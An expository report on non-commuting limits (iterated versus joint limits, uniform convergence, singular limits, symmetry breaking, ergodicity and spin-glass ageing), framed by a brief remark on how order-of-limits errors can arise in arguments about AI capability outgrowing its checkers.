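# Non-commuting limits and order-of-limits errors in arguments about AI capability

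## What it means for two limits not to commute

When a quantity depends on two variables and each is taken to a limit, the two limits fail to commute if the result depends on which is taken first. The subject is part of analysis, the branch of mathematics that makes calculus rigorous, but it also matters in statistics and in physics, where the standard example is a magnet. In *A Geometrical Method for the Treatment of Uniform Convergence* (1896), Osgood listed four routine steps of calculus, such as integrating an infinite series term by term, and pointed out that each swaps the order of two limits, which sometimes gives a wrong answer.

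Arguments about artificial intelligence can have the same structure. Someone may assume that an AI system's capability (how well it performs the tasks in question) grows without bound while the people or programs that check its work stay the same, and then work out what happens "in the limit". If the checkers are improving too, the answer may or may not change. An order-of-limits error is applying the answer from one order of limits to a system whose actual values lie where that order does not hold. Checking an argument for this error takes little mathematics beyond school algebra and a careful understanding of limits.

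### Limits in one variable and in two

A quantity f(n) has the limit L as n goes to infinity if, for any positive tolerance, there is a point past which f(n) stays within that tolerance of L. For example, n/(n + 1) differs from 1 by 1/(n + 1), so it is within 0.01 of 1 for every n above 99, and within 0.001 for every n above 999. Its limit is 1, although the fraction never equals 1. A statement about infinity is shorthand for a statement about large finite numbers, and it is easy to forget to ask how large those numbers must be.

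One way to take a limit in two variables is the iterated limit, in which x goes to infinity with y held fixed, and only then does y go to its own limit. As Kadelburg and Marjanović (2005) explain in *Interchanging Two Limits*, the first step yields a function of y, because each fixed y may give a different limit, and the second step takes the limit of that function. So "x first" means that x goes all the way to infinity while y stays at some ordinary value.

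Both variables can also go to infinity together in a stated relation, such as y = 3x or y = x², which gives a joint limit along a path. If every path gives the same number, that number is called the double limit. Kadelburg and Marjanović prove that when the double limit and the inner limits exist, the iterated limits must equal the double limit. So if the two iterated limits differ, there is no double limit, and no single number is the answer when both variables are large.

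Statisticians draw the same distinction under other names. *Linear Regression Limit Theory for Nonstationary Panel Data* (1999) deals with data on many units, such as firms or countries, over many periods. It distinguishes "sequential" limits, in which either the number of units or the number of periods goes to infinity first, from "joint" limits, in which both go to infinity together.

### Three small functions

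The three functions below are toys, and the arithmetic on them is done here. The first is

f(x, y) = x/(x + y), with x and y both going to infinity.

If y is fixed at a million and x grows, x eventually becomes much larger than y and f approaches 1. The same happens for any other fixed y, so taking the limit in x first gives 1. If x is fixed instead and y grows, the denominator grows while the numerator stays the same, and f approaches 0. Taking the limit in y first therefore gives 0.

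Along the path y = cx, the x cancels:

x/(x + cx) = 1/(1 + c).

With c = 1 the answer is 1/2, with c = 3 it is 1/4, and a suitable c produces any number strictly between 0 and 1. The answer depends only on the ratio y/x, not on the sizes of x and y. A combination that determines the outcome when both variables are extreme is called a scaling variable. The two iterated limits correspond to extreme values of this ratio, with y/x near zero when the x limit is taken first and very large when the y limit is taken first.

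In a real system, x and y each have a single finite value, so calling x "effectively infinite" is a claim about the ratio of x to y. For f to be within 0.01 of 1, x must be more than 99 times y. An x of a billion is not large enough if y is also a billion.

In Osgood's example, both variables shrink to zero, and the two orders of taking the limits give −1 and +1. Kadelburg and Marjanović give an example with the same two values, (x − y + x² + y²)/(x + y). Close to zero the squared terms are negligible, which leaves (x − y)/(x + y). This equals 2x/(x + y) − 1, which is the first toy function rescaled to run from −1 to +1.

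It would be natural to conclude that the trouble disappears once both variables grow in step. The second function shows otherwise:

f(x, y) = x²/(x² + y).

The iterated limits are again 1 when x goes to infinity first and 0 when y does. If y = cx, the fraction becomes x/(x + c), which goes to 1 for any fixed c. So even when y grows in proportion to x, the limit is the same as when x goes to infinity first. To change the limit, y must grow at least as fast as x². Along y = cx² the limit is 1/(1 + c), so the scaling variable is y/x².

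| x | y | x/(x + y) | x²/(x² + y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.999 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000,000 | 0.000001 | 0.001 |

The result therefore depends on how fast the two variables grow relative to each other, and that depends on how each one is measured. If someone measures u = x² instead of x, the second function becomes u/(u + y), which has the same form as the first. "In proportion" has no fixed meaning until it is clear which measure of each variable is meant.

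Peter Phillips studied an estimator for panel data with n units and T periods, in which each period's value carries over to the next with a weight of 1 + c/T^γ. He found that whether the order of limits matters depends on how fast this weight approaches 1 as T grows, which is set by γ. For γ between 0 and 1, the estimator's errors have the same bell-shaped limiting distribution whether n and T go to infinity one after the other or together. At γ = 1 the distribution is still bell-shaped but its variance changes. Above 1, joint convergence fails and the sequential limits differ.

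The third function goes to zero instead of infinity:

f(x, y) = xy/(x² + y²), with x and y both shrinking to 0.

If x goes to 0 first with y fixed and nonzero, the numerator of xy/(x² + y²) goes to 0 and the denominator goes to y², so the iterated limit is 0. By symmetry the other order also gives 0, so the limits commute. But away from the origin, the function equals 1/2 along the line y = x, and c/(1 + c²) along y = cx. The two orders can therefore agree on 0 even though the function has a nonzero limit along every straight line into the origin except the two axes.

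*Width and Depth Limits Commute During Training in Linear Residual Networks* (2026) defines what it means for limits to commute in a neural network's width (the number of units in each layer) and depth (the number of layers). The limits commute only if the output converges to the same value as the smaller of width and depth goes to infinity, regardless of how fast width grows relative to depth. This is stricter than requiring the two iterated limits to agree, and xy/(x² + y²) would fail the equivalent test.

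In plain multi-layer neural networks, the scaling variable is the ratio of depth to width. *Commutative Width and Depth Scaling in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) reports earlier findings that this ratio works as an effective depth. If the limits do not commute, a network much wider than it is deep should behave quite differently from one much deeper than it is wide. Whether they commute depends on the network's design. *Width and Depth Limits Commute in Residual Networks* (Hayou, 2023) considers residual networks, where each layer adds a correction to the signal passing through. If the corrections are scaled so that the output does not grow without bound, the two limits commute, at least before training. Hayou argues that this explains why a theory that takes width to infinity first still gives practical insight into networks about as deep as they are wide. Taking limits in the "wrong" order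 can therefore be sound if someone has shown that the order makes no difference.

### Uniform convergence, and when the order does not matter

As x grows with y fixed, x/(x + y) approaches 1. Its distance from that limit is y/(x + y), which drops below 0.01 once x passes 99y. That threshold is 990 for y = 10 and 99,000,000 for y = 1,000,000. Because it grows in proportion to y, no single threshold works for every y.

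Convergence is pointwise when, for each tolerance, every value x of the other variable has a threshold, which may depend on x. It is uniform when, for each tolerance, one threshold works for every x. In UCLA's *MATH 131BH notes* (2026), the two definitions differ only in the order of two phrases: "for every x" comes before "there exists a threshold" in the pointwise definition and after it in the uniform one. Osgood describes uniform convergence as an order of choice: first the tolerance, then the threshold, then any value of x.

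The UCLA notes give a simple example of what goes wrong without uniformity. An infinite grid has a 1 at position (m, n) if m ≤ n and a 0 otherwise. As n grows with m fixed, the entries eventually all equal 1, but as m grows with n fixed, they eventually all equal 0. For each m, the ones begin at n = m, so no single n is large enough for every m.

Osgood's example is about the area under the curve nx·e^(−nx²) between x = 0 and x = 1. At any fixed x, the height goes to 0 as n grows, so the limiting curve is flat and encloses no area. But the area under the nth curve is ½(1 − e^(−n)), which goes to ½. Each curve has a peak, which gets taller and narrower and moves towards x = 0 as n increases. By this report's calculation, the peak is at about x = 0.07 with a height of about 4.3 when n = 100, and at about x = 0.007 with a height of about 43 when n = 10,000. Once the peak has passed a given point,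 the height there falls towards 0, but the area moves with the peak. Osgood drew a narrow belt around the limiting curve and observed that uniform convergence means that all the later curves lie wholly inside the belt. These curves don't converge uniformly, because the peak always sticks out of the belt.

He was arguing against a principle that he said mathematical physicists applied rather freely: "Whatever is true of the variable is true of the limit". Good mathematicians had relied on it, including Cauchy, who stated in 1821 that a convergent sum of continuous functions is always continuous. According to Kadelburg and Marjanović, Abel restricted the claim to uniformly convergent sums in 1826 and proved it correctly.

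The Moore–Osgood theorem gives a sufficient condition for two limits to commute. Suppose f(x, y) has a limit as x → a for each fixed y, and a limit as y → b for each fixed x, where a and b may be infinite. If convergence to at least one of these limits is uniform in the fixed variable, then both iterated limits and the double limit exist, and all three are equal. The University of New Mexico's *The Moore-Osgood Theorem on Exchanging Limits* states the same condition.

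Kadelburg and Marjanović's proof shows what uniformity contributes. Suppose the convergence in x is uniform. Then there is a single value x* such that, whenever x is at least x*, f is within a small error of its x-limit for every y. For any two points far out in both variables, the proof starts with f at the first point, moves to the x-limit at the same y, and then moves to f at x* and that y. Because x* is fixed, the ordinary limit in y applies, and two steps through that limit lead to f at x* and the second point's y. Two more steps, through the x-limit at that y, lead to f at the second point. Each of the six steps changes the value by at most a sixth of the tolerance, so any two far-out values of f are within the tolerance of each other, whatever path led to them. Without uniformity the first step fails, because no single x* would work for every y.

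A small change to the first toy function, also invented here, makes it satisfy the condition. Suppose y has no further effect once it reaches 10, so that f = x/(x + y) for y below 10 and f = x/(x + 10) from there on. The distance from 1 is now at most 10/(x + 10), a bound that doesn't depend on y, so x = 990 brings f within 0.01 of 1 for every y. Both orders give 1, and so does every path along which x and y both grow without bound. The limits can be exchanged because y can lower f by only a bounded amount, and that bound shrinks to zero as x grows. An argument that fixes one variable and takes the other to its limit can be defended by showing that such a bound exists.

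Uniform convergence is sufficient but not necessary for two iterated limits to agree. The function xy/(x² + y²) has equal iterated limits even though it does not converge uniformly in either variable, which is why those limits do not determine its behavior along the diagonal.

### Singular limits

*Singular Limits* (Berry, 2002) opens with the example of finding a maggot in a bitten apple. Finding half a maggot is worse than finding a whole one, and finding a third is worse still, because the less of it remains, the more the eater may have swallowed. An apple with no visible maggot probably never had one, so finding none is not the worst outcome, even though extending the series would imply that it is. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) expresses this numerically. Someone who finds 1/n of a maggot has eaten 1 − 1/n of it, which approaches a whole maggot as n grows,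 but someone who finds none may have eaten none.

A limit is singular when what happens at the limiting value differs in kind from what happens arbitrarily close to it. Berry holds that limits in physics are usually singular, and his examples include the limits from quantum to classical mechanics and from a viscous fluid to one with no viscosity. Palmer adds that a wing gets lift in air of any viscosity, however small, but none in an idealised fluid with exactly zero viscosity. His main example is weather forecasting. Suppose that a model forecasts well for 7 days, that halving its grid spacing adds 3.5 days, and that each further halving adds half as much time as the one before. The total is 7 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …), or 14 days, and no refinement can extend the forecast beyond that. The forecast could run indefinitely only if the initial error were exactly zero. Palmer says that nobody knows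 whether the equations of fluid motion strictly have this property.

Singular limits and non-commuting limits are easy to confuse. The maggot example involves one variable, the fraction found, and compares very small values of it with zero. Non-commuting limits involve two variables, neither of which has to reach its limiting value, and compare the results of taking the limits in different orders. One can still produce the other. The UCLA notes consider nx/(1 + nx). For any finite n, this is a smooth curve that starts at 0 when x = 0 and climbs towards 1 as x grows. As n goes to infinity, the curve becomes a jump, with value 0 at x = 0 and 1 for every positive x. The jump is a singular limit in x alone, but it exists only because n went to infinity first. If x had gone to zero first, the answer would have been 0. Substituting y for 1/x turns the expression into n/(n + y), which is the first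 toy function.

One of Berry's illustrations has a second variable of this sort. When two torches shine on the same wall, the wave theory of light predicts fringes with a brightness anywhere between 0 and 4 times that of one torch, whereas common sense predicts a spot twice as bright. As the wavelength shrinks, the fringes get ever closer together without fading, which makes the limit singular. The doubled brightness reappears only because any real detector averages over many fringes.

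This report extends Berry's account by treating the detector's width as the second variable. If the detector is centred on a bright fringe and r is its width divided by the fringe spacing, the average brightness it records is 2 + 2 sin(πr)/(πr). The reading goes to 4 if the detector shrinks first, at a fixed wavelength, but to 2 if the wavelength shrinks first, with a fixed detector. If both shrink together so that the detector stays half as wide as the fringe spacing, the reading stays at about 3.3.

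## Spontaneous symmetry breaking: large size against small field

A permanent magnet's north and south poles give it a direction, although the equations for its atoms favour none. Each atom acts as a tiny magnet, or spin. Neighbouring spins have the least energy when they are parallel, but rotating all the spins through the same angle leaves the energy unchanged. Physicists call it spontaneous symmetry breaking when a stable state has less symmetry than the laws that govern it.

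An exercise in *An Introduction to Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking* (Beekman, Rademaker and van Wezel, 2019) shows that the average magnetisation of any finite magnet is exactly zero at every temperature, which seems to imply that no magnet has a north pole. At a given temperature, the equilibrium probability of an arrangement of spins depends only on its energy. Reversing every spin gives another arrangement with the same energy, so the two are equally likely and their magnetisations cancel.

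The usual solution is to add a weak magnetic field that favours one direction, then let the field go to zero. The remaining magnetization depends on whether the number of spins goes to infinity before or after the field vanishes.

### A block of spins in a field

The simplest model that shows this is a block of N spins locked together, so that they all point up or all point down. Each spin has a magnetic moment μ, its strength as a magnet. The field h points up, T is the temperature, and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The block's energy is −Nμh when it points up and +Nμh when it points down. The calculation here is not taken from a cited source.

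In equilibrium a state of energy E has a probability proportional to e^(−E/kT). Writing x for Nμh/kT, the block points up with probability e^x/(e^x + e^(−x)) and down with probability e^(−x)/(e^x + e^(−x)). The difference between the two is the average magnetisation as a fraction of its maximum:

m = tanh(Nμh/kT).

The function tanh x is 0 at x = 0, roughly equal to x while x is small, and within 1% of 1 once x passes 3.

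If N is fixed and the field goes to zero, m goes to 0, however large N is. If the field is fixed at a positive value and N goes to infinity, m goes to 1 and stays there when the field is then reduced to zero. Along the path h = c/N, m = tanh(μc/kT), which can be any value between 0 and 1, depending on c. At a given temperature, m depends only on the product Nh.

Suppose each spin has a moment of one Bohr magneton, the natural unit of an electron's magnetism, about 9.27 × 10⁻²⁴ joules per tesla. At 300 K, about room temperature, kT is 4.14 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At a field of about 450/N tesla, x equals 1 and m is 0.76. This crossover field separates the two regimes, and the table compares it with the Earth's magnetic field, taken as 5 × 10⁻⁵ tesla.

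| Number of spins | Crossover field (tesla) | Magnetisation in the Earth's field |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.11 |
| 10,000,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.81 |
| 100,000,000 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 4.5 × 10⁻²⁰ | 1.00 |

A gram of iron contains about 10²² atoms. An experimenter would have to shield a block that size from fields some 10¹⁵ times weaker than the Earth's to see zero average magnetisation. For a block of a thousand spins, the Earth's field is negligible, and taking the field to zero first gives nearly the right answer.

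The locked block is a crude model. In a real magnet, heat knocks individual spins out of line, and above a certain temperature they no longer line up at all. In some magnets, the spins can also point in more than two directions. For a block that can point in any direction, the same reasoning gives m = coth x − 1/x, with the same x and the same two limits, though m at x = 1 is only 0.31.

Temperature is a third variable in the same ratio. If T goes to zero while N and h are fixed, x goes to infinity and the block is fully magnetised, whatever its size. Taking T to zero first and then removing the field therefore gives full magnetisation, even for ten spins. The magnetisation of such a block goes to zero only if the field is removed while T is still above zero.

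The graph of m against the field is a smooth curve through the origin. Its slope there is Nμ/kT, so the curve steepens into a jump as N grows, much as nx/(1 + nx) does as n grows. Landsman (2018), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Quantum Systems*, discusses a similar sequence of curves and points out that the growing slope indicates the jump well before the limit.

The block's other equilibrium properties follow from its free energy, which is −(kT/N) ln(2 cosh x) per spin and goes to zero whichever limit is taken first. The magnetisation does depend on the order, because it is the rate at which the free energy falls as the field rises, and at infinite N the free energy has a kink at zero field. Two limits can therefore commute for a quantity but not for its slope.

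### Quasi-averages

The mathematical physicist Nikolai Bogoliubov generalised the order of limits that gives a magnet its magnetisation into a method for calculating what he called quasi-averages. One adds a symmetry-breaking term to the energy, calculates the average with that term present, takes the thermodynamic limit (N and the volume go to infinity at constant density), and only then removes the term. An ordinary average, calculated without the term or with the term removed while the system is still finite, is zero. Yukalov and Yukalova (2025), in *Ordering in statistical systems on the way to the thermodynamic limit*, stress that the limits must be taken in this order.

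They add that the symmetry-breaking term can also go to zero as the size grows, provided that it shrinks slightly more slowly than the size grows. For the block of spins, if h = c/N^a, then x is proportional to N^(1−a). For any a below 1, x grows without bound and the block approaches full magnetisation even though the field is vanishing, while for a above 1 the magnetisation goes to zero. With a field of 1/√N tesla at room temperature, m is 0.07 for a thousand spins and 0.98 for a million. The quasi-average is therefore correct for a family of joint limits, with the borderline at a = 1, where the field shrinks as 1/N.

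Yukalov and Yukalova focus on how order builds up while N is still finite. They measure it with an order index. For a magnet, they take the matrix of correlations between every pair of spins and divide the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue by the logarithm of its trace. A large eigenvalue means that many spins vary together. The index is zero or negative when there is no order, and it approaches 1 as N goes to infinity if there is any magnetisation. By their formula, the index turns positive at 13 spins if the magnetisation is half its maximum, and at 301 spins if it is a tenth. In the second case, the index is still only about 0.91 at 10²² spins. The formula takes the magnetisation as given, so it describes how order becomes collective but doesn't explain why the magnet has a direction.

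### The quantum version

In quantum mechanics the problem arises even at zero temperature. For almost any realistic finite system, the lowest-energy state, or ground state, is unique. Applying a symmetry of the equations to the ground state gives a state of the same energy, and since only one state has that energy, the ground state must be symmetric too.

Beekman and colleagues consider a crystal whose energy is the same wherever it sits. Its ground state therefore has zero total momentum and, by the uncertainty principle, a position spread evenly over all of space, whereas an everyday solid object such as a chair has a definite position. They add a weak spring of strength s that pulls the crystal's centre of mass towards one point. For N atoms of mass m, the ground state is then a bell-shaped packet whose squared width is ħ/√(2mNs), where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. If s goes to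 zero first, the crystal spreads over all of space. If N goes to infinity first, the crystal sits at a single point and stays there when the spring is removed. As with the block of spins, only the product Ns matters, so the width stays constant along the path s = c/N.

They also calculate that a very weak spring is enough for a cubic centimetre of iron. If the spring pulls with a force of about 10⁻²¹ newtons at a distance of one centimetre, which is near the limit of what anyone can measure, the packet is about 2 × 10⁻¹² metres wide, less than a hundredth of the spacing between the atoms. But the ground-state energy goes to zero whichever limit is taken first.

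Their second example is the antiferromagnet, in which neighbouring spins prefer to point in opposite directions. The spins form two interleaved sublattices, and in the familiar picture one points up and the other down. The true ground state of the finite model has no preferred axis and resembles a superposition of that arrangement in every orientation. A ladder of states called the tower of states lies just above it in energy, with a spacing of order J/N, where J is the coupling strength between neighbours. A field that pushes the two sublattices in opposite directions can combine these states into one with a definite axis. The difference between the sublattices is zero if the field vanishes before N goes to infinity, but takes its largest possible value if N goes to infinity first.

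The crossover occurs at a different field strength than in the block of spins. The field's effect on the energy is proportional to N times the field, while the energy spacing it must overcome shrinks as J/N. The two are equal at a field of about J/N², so the scaling variable is N² times the field. A field that shrinks as 1/N, which leaves the warm block partly magnetised, is therefore strong enough to align a large antiferromagnet completely at zero temperature.

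*Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking and Frustrated Phases* (Casasola, Hernaski and colleagues, 2021) finds a tower with the same 1/N spacing in another lattice model. The tower's contribution to the free energy per site vanishes as N goes to infinity, so measurements of heat or pressure on a large sample would not reveal it.

The spacing can be far smaller still. The quantum Ising chain is a row of spins that prefer to align with their neighbours, all up or all down, while a sideways field tends to flip them. If the sideways field is not too strong, the ground state for large N is an equal superposition of "all up" and "all down". Landsman explains that one other state lies just above it, separated by a gap Δ that shrinks exponentially with N, roughly as e^(−CN) for some constant C. van de Ven (2022), in *Emergent phenomena in Nature*, gives both orders of limits for this chain. Removing a small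 upward or downward field first leaves the symmetric state, whereas taking N to infinity first leaves one of the two directions, determined by the sign of the field.

A two-state calculation made for this report connects the two results. If the field lowers the energy of each upward spin by ε and raises that of each downward spin by ε, the magnetisation is r/√(1 + r²), where r = 2Nε/Δ. Because Δ shrinks exponentially with N, r still goes to infinity when ε falls as 1/N² or any other power of 1/N.

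The Heisenberg ferromagnet, a standard quantum model of a magnet whose spins can point in any direction, is an exception to this pattern. Van de Ven notes that it has many ground states of equal energy even at finite size. At zero temperature, any nonzero field selects one of them, however few spins there are. The order of limits matters for this magnet only above zero temperature, as in the block of spins.

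### A system in which the orders agree

If the spins in the block are no longer locked together, each responds to the field by itself, and the magnetisation per spin becomes

m = tanh(μh/kT).

The result does not depend on the number of spins, N, so the magnetization goes to zero as the field is removed, whether N goes to infinity before, after or at the same time. The crossover field is about 450 tesla for either a thousand spins or 10²². A large number of spins can produce a spontaneous direction only if the spins also act together.

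Beekman and colleagues make the same point with an ideal gas of non-interacting particles. Moving any one particle of the gas leaves the energy unchanged, which makes this a local symmetry, whereas in a crystal all the atoms must move together. Suppose a spring of strength s holds one particle of mass m. By a calculation made for this report, the variance of its position is ħ/(2√(ms)) and its kinetic energy is ħ√(s/m)/4. Neither depends on the number of particles, N, so as the spring weakens, the particle spreads out over all space even when N is infinite.

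The gas illustrates Elitzur's theorem, the general result that a continuous local symmetry cannot break spontaneously. According to Beekman and colleagues, the central step in the proof is showing that such systems have no singular limit of the kind found in crystals and magnets.

The systems in this section differ in how quickly the crossover field falls as N grows:

| System | Crossover field |
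|---|---|
| Locked block of spins at fixed temperature | falls as 1/N |
| Crystal in its ground state | falls as 1/N |
| Antiferromagnet in its ground state | falls as 1/N² |
| Quantum Ising chain in its ground state | falls exponentially |
| Unlocked spins at fixed temperature | does not depend on N |

For the crystal, the "field" is the spring strength that confines it to a given width.

### Landsman's objection

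Landsman objects that the usual order of limits does not by itself explain why real samples have a direction. Taking N to infinity and then removing the field correctly gives a broken symmetry, but for an infinite system. Real magnets are finite, and for every finite N, quantum theory with no field gives a single symmetric ground state. This conflicts with a principle Landsman takes from the philosopher John Earman, that an effect is not genuine if it disappears when the idealisation is removed.

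Beekman and colleagues are also wary of the infinite system, and call the thermodynamic limit "a rather useless limit" for nearly all realistic applications. They compare a magnet to a pencil balanced on its tip. A perfectly upright pencil stays up however sharp it becomes, and an infinitely sharp one falls at the slightest tilt, but no real pencil is perfectly upright or infinitely sharp. A real pencil whose centre of mass is 9 cm above a flat tip 1 mm across falls once it leans more than about 0.3 degrees. With a tip of 0.1 mm, the angle is about 0.03 degrees. Whether the pencil falls depends on the ratio of the tilt to the width of the tip, and an explanation of why a particular pencil fell has to mention an actual tilt.

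Landsman proposes keeping the small symmetry-breaking field in the calculation. A real magnet is never perfectly symmetric, because its material has defects and its surroundings exert small forces on it. Removing the field at the end of the calculation removes what gives a finite sample its direction. If the field is kept, the symmetric ground state is extremely fragile because the gap is exponentially small. Taking C = 1 and a coupling of 1 in the two-state formula above, with a disturbance of ε = 10⁻⁶/N², the magnetisation is 0.004 for 10 spins and 0.9998 for 20. These values are only illustrative, but they show that the argument can apply even to very small samples.

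Landsman accepts the odd-sounding consequence that, strictly speaking, spontaneous symmetry breaking does not exist. Small systems stay symmetric, an actual disturbance breaks the symmetry of large ones, and no system is infinite. A large magnet with perfectly symmetric equations and no contact with its surroundings would remain in a superposition of opposite magnetizations. How long a magnet keeps its direction once it has one is a separate question.

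van de Ven tested the remedy numerically on a single quantum particle in a landscape with two equal valleys. Here the limit of large size becomes the limit of small ħ, which is equivalent to making the particle heavier. He added a small dip on one side, a tenth as deep as the hill between the valleys is high, without touching the bottom of either valley. At ħ = 0.5 the particle's ground state still covered both sides about equally, but by ħ = 0.01 it had settled on the side with the dip. The symmetry broke at a finite value of ħ, as Landsman's account requires.

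Van de Ven reports that the same kind of disturbance did not make the ground state settle anywhere, at any value of ħ, when the two valleys were replaced by a circular one, which has a continuous range of lowest points. Van de Ven suggests that the disturbance may have to cover a larger region. Landsman had expected the extension to larger symmetry groups to be a technical matter. A tiny field is enough to break the continuous symmetries of the crystal and the antiferromagnet, but that field acts on every atom at once. It is less clear whether a few local defects could do the same.

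## Ergodicity breaking: long time against large size

The averages in the previous section run over all the states a magnet could be in, weighted by their probability. Someone measuring a single magnet instead averages its behavior over time. In an ergodic system, the two averages agree once the time is long enough. How long that takes usually depends on the size of the system, so time and size are a second pair of variables whose limits may not commute.

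### Time averages and averages over states

The exact definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Statistical Mechanics* (2023) gives it, contains a limit. A system is ergodic if, as time goes to infinity, the fraction of time it spends in any region of its state space equals the fraction of the space that the region fills, for almost every starting state. An ergodic system therefore spends a third of its time in a region that fills a third of the space. (At a fixed temperature, each region counts in proportion to its equilibrium probability.)

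The infinite time in this definition includes events that nobody will ever see. An isolated gas whose molecules all start in the left half of a box soon fills the whole box, but a theorem of Poincaré's implies that it must eventually return close to its starting state. Zermelo raised this in 1896 as an objection to the idea that gases spread out irreversibly, and a common reply is that the return takes longer than the age of the universe. A rough calculation made here shows how quickly the wait grows with the number of molecules. If each of N molecules is equally likely to be in either half, all of them are on the left with probability 1/2^N. If their positions reshuffle a thousand times a second, 20 molecules gather on the left about every 17 minutes, and 100 molecules about every 4 × 10¹⁹ years.

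Ergodicity breaks when a system stays in one part of its state space for as long as anyone could observe it. R. G. Palmer (1982), in *Broken ergodicity*, calls such a part a component and treats broken symmetry as a special case. He recommends computing thermal averages over one component at a time. For a magnet that points up, averaging over only the upward states gives a nonzero magnetisation without an applied field.

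### A magnet that eventually reverses

*Emergent electrostatics in planar XY spin models* (Faulkner, 2025) works through the case of the two-dimensional Ising model, a square grid of spins that each point up or down. Below a critical temperature, most of the spins point the same way. Suppose there is no field and most spins start up. Heat keeps flipping individual spins, and in a finite grid there is always some chance that enough of them flip to reverse the majority. Given unlimited time, this happens repeatedly and the time-averaged magnetisation goes to zero, as the tanh formula also gives at zero field. But the typical wait for a reversal grows without bound as the grid gets larger. If the number of spins goes to infinity first, the probability of a reversal within any finite time is zero, and the magnetisation is permanent. Above the critical temperature, reversals come quickly at any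 size, and the order of the limits makes no difference.

Faulkner also shows that whether the magnetisation changes sign depends on how the spins move. In a low-temperature simulation of a 64 × 64 grid that flipped one spin at a time, the magnetisation never changed sign. On the same grid, a second method, which flips whole clusters of aligned spins together, switched the magnetisation back and forth between up and down. Both methods have the same equilibrium probabilities, so those probabilities alone do not determine how long a simulation must run to sample both signs.

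The difference arises because reversing the grid one spin at a time requires a patch of downward spins to grow into a band right across it, which the cluster method does not require. The two edges of the band add free energy in proportion to their length. An estimate made for this report, using Onsager's exact formula for the free energy of an edge, puts the total at about 180 kT for a 64 × 64 grid at half the critical temperature. The chance of reaching such a state is then of the order of e^(−180), or 10⁻⁷⁸.

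### Reversal times of magnetic grains

A small magnetic grain is a simpler case, because its spins turn together. The grain has two preferred directions, and to get from one to the other it must pass through directions of higher energy. The height of this barrier is roughly proportional to the grain's volume. The standard estimate of the average time between reversals is the Néel–Arrhenius law:

τ = 10⁻⁹ s × e^(barrier/kT).

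In effect, heat gives the grain about a billion chances a second to cross, and each succeeds with probability e^(−barrier/kT).

If reversals come at random, the average magnetisation of a large set of grains that all start magnetised upward falls to e^(−2t/τ) of its starting value after a time t. The table is calculated here for round grains at 300 K, with an illustrative barrier of 10⁵ joules per cubic metre.

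| Barrier | Grain diameter | Average time between reversals | Magnetisation left after a minute | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kT | 11.7 nm | half a second | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 30 kT | 13.3 nm | 3 hours | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| 40 kT | 14.7 nm | 7 years | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| 60 kT | 16.8 nm | 3.6 billion years | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The average magnetization of any grain in the table goes to zero as time goes to infinity, but if time is fixed and the grain grows, it becomes a permanent magnet. The crossover comes at t ≈ τ, where the barrier is about kT ln(t/10⁻⁹ s), or 25 kT for a minute, 40 kT for ten years and 61 kT for the age of the universe. A grain that holds its direction for a minute would need to be only about 35% wider to hold it for the age of the universe.

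When time and size are both large, the outcome therefore depends on how the logarithm of the time compares with the barrier. Suppose that both go to infinity together, with the barrier equal to a × kT × ln(t/10⁻⁹ s). Then t/τ equals (t/10⁻⁹ s)^(1−a), so the magnetisation survives if a is above 1 and disappears if a is below 1. Time has to grow exponentially with the grain's volume to change the result. If it grows only as a power of the volume, even the tenth power, the result is the same as when size goes to infinity first. In the Ising grid the barrier grows with the length of a side, so the time must grow exponentially with the square root of the number of spins.

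Many materials have barriers of all heights. By the same law, after a time t such a material should have crossed most barriers below kT ln(t/10⁻⁹ s), while higher ones still confine it. *A New Look at Broken Ergodicity* (1994) tested this on random walks over rough energy landscapes. It found that the height of the confining barriers grows with the logarithm of time in one dimension, but that this rule needs modifying in higher dimensions.

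### Ageing in spin glasses

Ordinary glass is a liquid that cooled too fast for its molecules to reach their equilibrium arrangement. A spin glass is a magnetic counterpart, for example copper with a few per cent of manganese atoms scattered through it. At random, some pairs of manganese spins have lower energy when parallel and others when opposed, and no arrangement gives every pair its lower energy. Below a glass temperature, each spin stays close to a fixed direction, but the directions look random and cancel out. Dahlberg, González-Adalid Pemartín and colleagues (2024), in *Spin-glass dynamics*, say that experiments essentially cannot reach thermal equilibrium below this temperature.

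In a typical experiment, the experimenter cools the sample in a weak magnetic field, waits for a time w, switches the field off, and measures the remaining magnetisation for a further time s. The magnetisation barely changes while the field is on, so until the early 1980s physicists thought the sample was in equilibrium. In 1984 Chamberlin and colleagues found that the later decay depended on w, which would have no effect in equilibrium. On a logarithmic time scale, the decay is usually fastest when s is about equal to w, so a sample that has waited ten times longer responds about ten times more slowly. This slowing with waiting time is called ageing.

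*Weak ergodicity breaking and aging in disordered systems* (Bouchaud, 1992) explains ageing with a simple model in which the system moves among many temporary states. The chance that a state lasts longer than τ falls as a power of τ, and ageing occurs when the power is small enough to make the average lifetime infinite. The longest stay so far then takes up a sizeable share of the elapsed time, so a sample that has waited an hour is probably in a state that lasts about an hour. The resulting formula for the decay agreed with experiments over nearly five orders of magnitude in time.

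An infinite average lifetime requires an unlimited supply of ever deeper traps. In *Models of traps and glass phenomenology*, Monthus and Bouchaud (1996) found a true transition to endless ageing when the number of barriers falls exponentially with their height. More generally, they expect "interrupted" ageing, which stops after a finite but possibly enormous time. *Evidence of aging in mean-field spin glass models*, a simulation study, notes that any finite system eventually reaches equilibrium and stops ageing, so the runs have to end well before then.

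Theorists who want to describe ageing therefore take size to infinity before time. Cugliandolo and Kurchan (1993) did this in *Analytical Solution of the Off-Equilibrium Dynamics of a Long Range Spin-Glass Model*, for a model in which spins interact in groups of three or more with random strengths. They made the number of spins infinite from the outset, then solved for long but finite times. *The out of equilibrium dynamics of the Sherrington-Kirkpatrick model* (2007) explains that the system crosses every barrier and reaches equilibrium if time goes to infinity first, but never equilibrates if size does, which is closer to what experimenters see.

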